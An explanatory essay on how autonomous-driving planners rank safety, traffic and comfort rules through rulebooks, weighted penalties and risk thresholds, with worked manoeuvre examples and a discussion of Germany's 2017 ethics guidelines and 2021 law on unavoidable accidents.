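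Large weights can make safety count for much more than comfort, but they don't give it strict priority. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a research planner with four levels of penalty, for safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. The planner penalises the square of each violation. If the weight on safety is 10,000 times the weight on comfort, a safety violation of 0.01 therefore adds the same penalty as a comfort violation of 1, because 10,000 × 0.01² = 1. Since small safety violations add so little penalty, a large enough gain in comfort can outweigh them.

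A weighted planner can still give engineers a record of which rules it broke and by how much. Hajieghrary and colleagues log this for each group of rules in every cycle. In 150 simulated traffic scenes, the planner followed the safety and traffic rules about as well on average as the recorded human drivers, but did two to three percentage points worse on speed limits and on staying on drivable surfaces.

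### Rulebooks and a worked manoeuvre

A rulebook is a set of rules in which some rules have priority over others and some pairs are left unranked. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the idea at the self-driving car company nuTonomy and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule measures how badly a trajectory violates it. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-priority rule that it violates less. This comparison is Pareto dominance if no rule has priority over any other, and strict priority if all the rules are in a single order.

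In their main example, a car meets an obstacle in its lane and has four possible trajectories.

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle? | Crosses the lane boundary? | Too close to the obstacle? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Not getting blocked has the highest priority, and a short path has the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance from the obstacle are in between, and neither has priority over the other.

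- **a against the others:** b, c and d are all better than a, because only a is blocked.
- **c against d:** c is better, because it is shorter and the two are otherwise the same.
- **b against c:** b gets too close, and c crosses the boundary. No higher-priority rule separates them, so they are incomparable.
- **b against d:** these are incomparable for the same reason. The shorter path of b doesn't help, because path length ranks below both of the rules in conflict.

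The maximal trajectories are b and c. A developer chooses between them by adding a priority. If lane keeping comes first, the order is b, c, d, a, and the car squeezes past within its lane. If clearance comes first, the order is c, d, b, a, and the car crosses the boundary. Censi and colleagues ran both versions in their planner and got these two behaviours.

The partial ordering is therefore a specification for developers, who keep adding priorities until the car has a total ordering. Censi and colleagues want national regulations to set the safety and liability priorities after public debate, and would leave many of the others to manufacturers. Their cars used about 15 rules, and they estimated that about 200, including one against scaring farm animals, would cover all of Massachusetts or Singapore.

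Some priorities are much more controversial than the choice between lane keeping and clearance. In another experiment, the car could not avoid a collision. When all collisions counted alike, it swerved and hit a vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding at-fault collisions had priority, it stayed in its lane and hit an oncoming vehicle there at a higher speed. Strict priority of this kind may limit a company's legal liability, but it protects people poorly, because the car would have a severe collision that is somebody else's fault rather than a slight one that is its own.

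### Rulebooks in 2026

The 2019 version compared outcomes after the fact, but a planner has to choose while other people's actions are still uncertain. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule a measure of risk and a threshold below which any risk is acceptable. A car that gives safety strict priority might never start a journey, and the threshold helps with this problem. A fixed threshold can't create a cycle, as treating small gaps as ties can, because each trajectory has its own figure for excess risk.

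In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second (an illustrative figure) approaches pedestrians on a pavement. Slowing down makes a collision more likely, because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross.

| Trajectory | Chance of hitting someone | Speed at impact (m/s) | Main drawback apart from collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 15 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 13.2 | Delays traffic slightly |
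| Brake hard to a stop | 0% | – | Delays traffic and jolts passengers |
| Move over by 1 metre | 0% | – | Leaves its position in the lane |

Avoiding collisions has the highest priority, followed by lane keeping. Traffic flow and comfort come below both and are not ranked against each other. If the designers accept a 0.1% chance of collision, the car keeps going. If they accept no chance of collision, it brakes hard, or moves over if they also accept a lane deviation of 1 metre. If they consider only the worst possible impact and accept one at 13.2 metres per second but not at 15, the car slows gently, even though a collision is then ten times as likely as if it kept going. The same priorities can therefore lead to any of these four actions, so a regulator who approved only the priorities would leave most of the decision open.

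The algorithm in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) first turns a rulebook into a total ordering. Earlier work had proved that this is always possible without contradicting the original rankings, and that a best option in the new ordering is maximal in the original one. The paper therefore assumes a total ordering "without loss of generality". This is correct if the aim is to find *some* maximal option. But in the obstacle example, b is best under one total ordering and c under another, so the choice of ordering still needs a justification.

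A planner could instead find all the maximal trajectories and leave the choice among them to a later step. In *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks*, Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn (2026) explain that the number of these trajectories can grow exponentially with the size of the map. Their algorithm finds a smaller set that approximates the full one, and in some tests it ran more than 100 times as fast as exact methods. The approximation relies on a tolerance for each rule, and a large tolerance can hide a real difference in safety. For example, with a tolerance of 100%, a trajectory that violates the top rule 1.9 times as much as another can count as approximately as good.

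Scoring can also erase incomparability. Chang and colleagues use a measure that gives each violated rule a penalty of 2ᵐ, where *m* is the number of rules with lower priority. In the obstacle example, lane keeping and clearance each have one rule below them, so violating either carries a penalty of 2. If path length is ignored, b and c get the same score, even though the rule ordering leaves them incomparable.

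### The German rules

Germany has restricted what a car may take into account in some of these choices. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the Federal Ministry of Transport published 20 guidelines for automated driving. They require cars to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. When an accident is unavoidable, Guideline 9 strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, sex or physical or mental condition. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the same guideline, those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

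The last two provisions about numbers seem to conflict. The commission's explanation resembles the argument in *Save the Five* that a general rule can reduce everyone's risk before anybody knows who the victims will be. The commission did not fully agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and the only question is how many to save.

Parliament put part of this into law in 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must take into account the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weight those lives differently based on personal features. The Act does not repeat the ban on offsetting victims. The number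 of people is not a personal feature, so this wording alone does not settle whether a car may be programmed to endanger fewer people.

A legal rule against using age excludes one consideration before the outcomes are compared, whereas incomparability is a result of comparing the considerations that remain. Suppose a car must hit either a child or an elderly person, all else being equal. With age excluded, the outcomes are tied. If the car could hit one of them slightly more slowly, the duty to reduce harm would favour that option, whichever person it was. If the outcomes were incomparable, such a small improvement might not settle the choice.

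Someone can also believe that a child's death is worse and still support the law, because they don't want companies or the state to act on such judgements. The ban on offsetting has a similar basis. In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that killing innocent passengers to save others would treat the passengers as mere objects and violate their dignity, so it did not need to decide whether more deaths are worse than fewer.

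The ban on personal features is harder to follow than it looks. Older people suffer worse injuries in collisions at the same speed, so software that predicts injury severity could treat people differently by age even if nobody designed it to. Engineers can avoid this by using the same injury model for every pedestrian, but this makes the predictions less accurate.

### Are trolley cases a distraction?

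Eckersley thinks that trolley problems have received too much attention. They arise only when a car can accurately foresee two disasters and deliberately choose between them but could not have avoided both earlier, which is very rare. Engineers have more pressing problems, such as recognising a cyclist from noisy sensor data. Eckersley suggests asking instead how cars should weigh the time saved by aggressive driving against the risk of accidents.

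Related cases do occur. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved towards the opposite side of the road to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it. Wongpiromsarn mentions a Tesla in Romania that swerved around a person who had fallen onto the road and collided with an oncoming car. The first case was not a trolley problem, because the car could avoid hitting anyone. In the second, someone could be hurt whether or not the car swerved, but the account doesn't show that the car predicted the collision. Both cases fit Eckersley's claim that deliberate choices between victims are rare, but they also show that designers still need a rule for emergencies.

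Wang cites the view that the real ethical issue in autonomous driving is how cars constantly distribute risk. Geisslinger and colleagues defended a similar shift in focus toward risk in *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (2021). They later built a planner that considers total risk, the person at greatest risk and equality between road users, among other principles. Even the distance at which a car passes a cyclist distributes risk when moving away from the cyclist brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. A fleet might pass cyclists 10 million times a year.

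| Position in the lane | Cyclists injured per year | Car occupants injured per year |
|---|---|---|
| Near the cyclist | 8 | 1 |
| Middle | 4 | 3 |
| Far from the cyclist | 2 | 6 |

No position dominates another. Suppose people agree that an injury to a cyclist counts one to two times as much as an injury to an occupant, since occupants benefit from the journey. The position near the cyclist is then worse than the other two at every weight in that range. The middle position is better than the far one if the injuries count equally (7 against 8) but worse if a cyclist's injury counts double (11 against 10), so those two are incomparable.

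Risk ethicists are therefore right about where most of the harm is, but ordinary driving also involves conflicts between people's interests. Choosing the middle position over the far one means two more injured cyclists and three fewer injured occupants every year. The main difference from trolley cases is that a regulator has time to consult cyclists and passengers for months, choose one of the two positions, and review it when injury figures arrive. The regulator can't assume that the risks even out, because someone who cycles every day and never rides in a self-driving car bears only the risk to cyclists.
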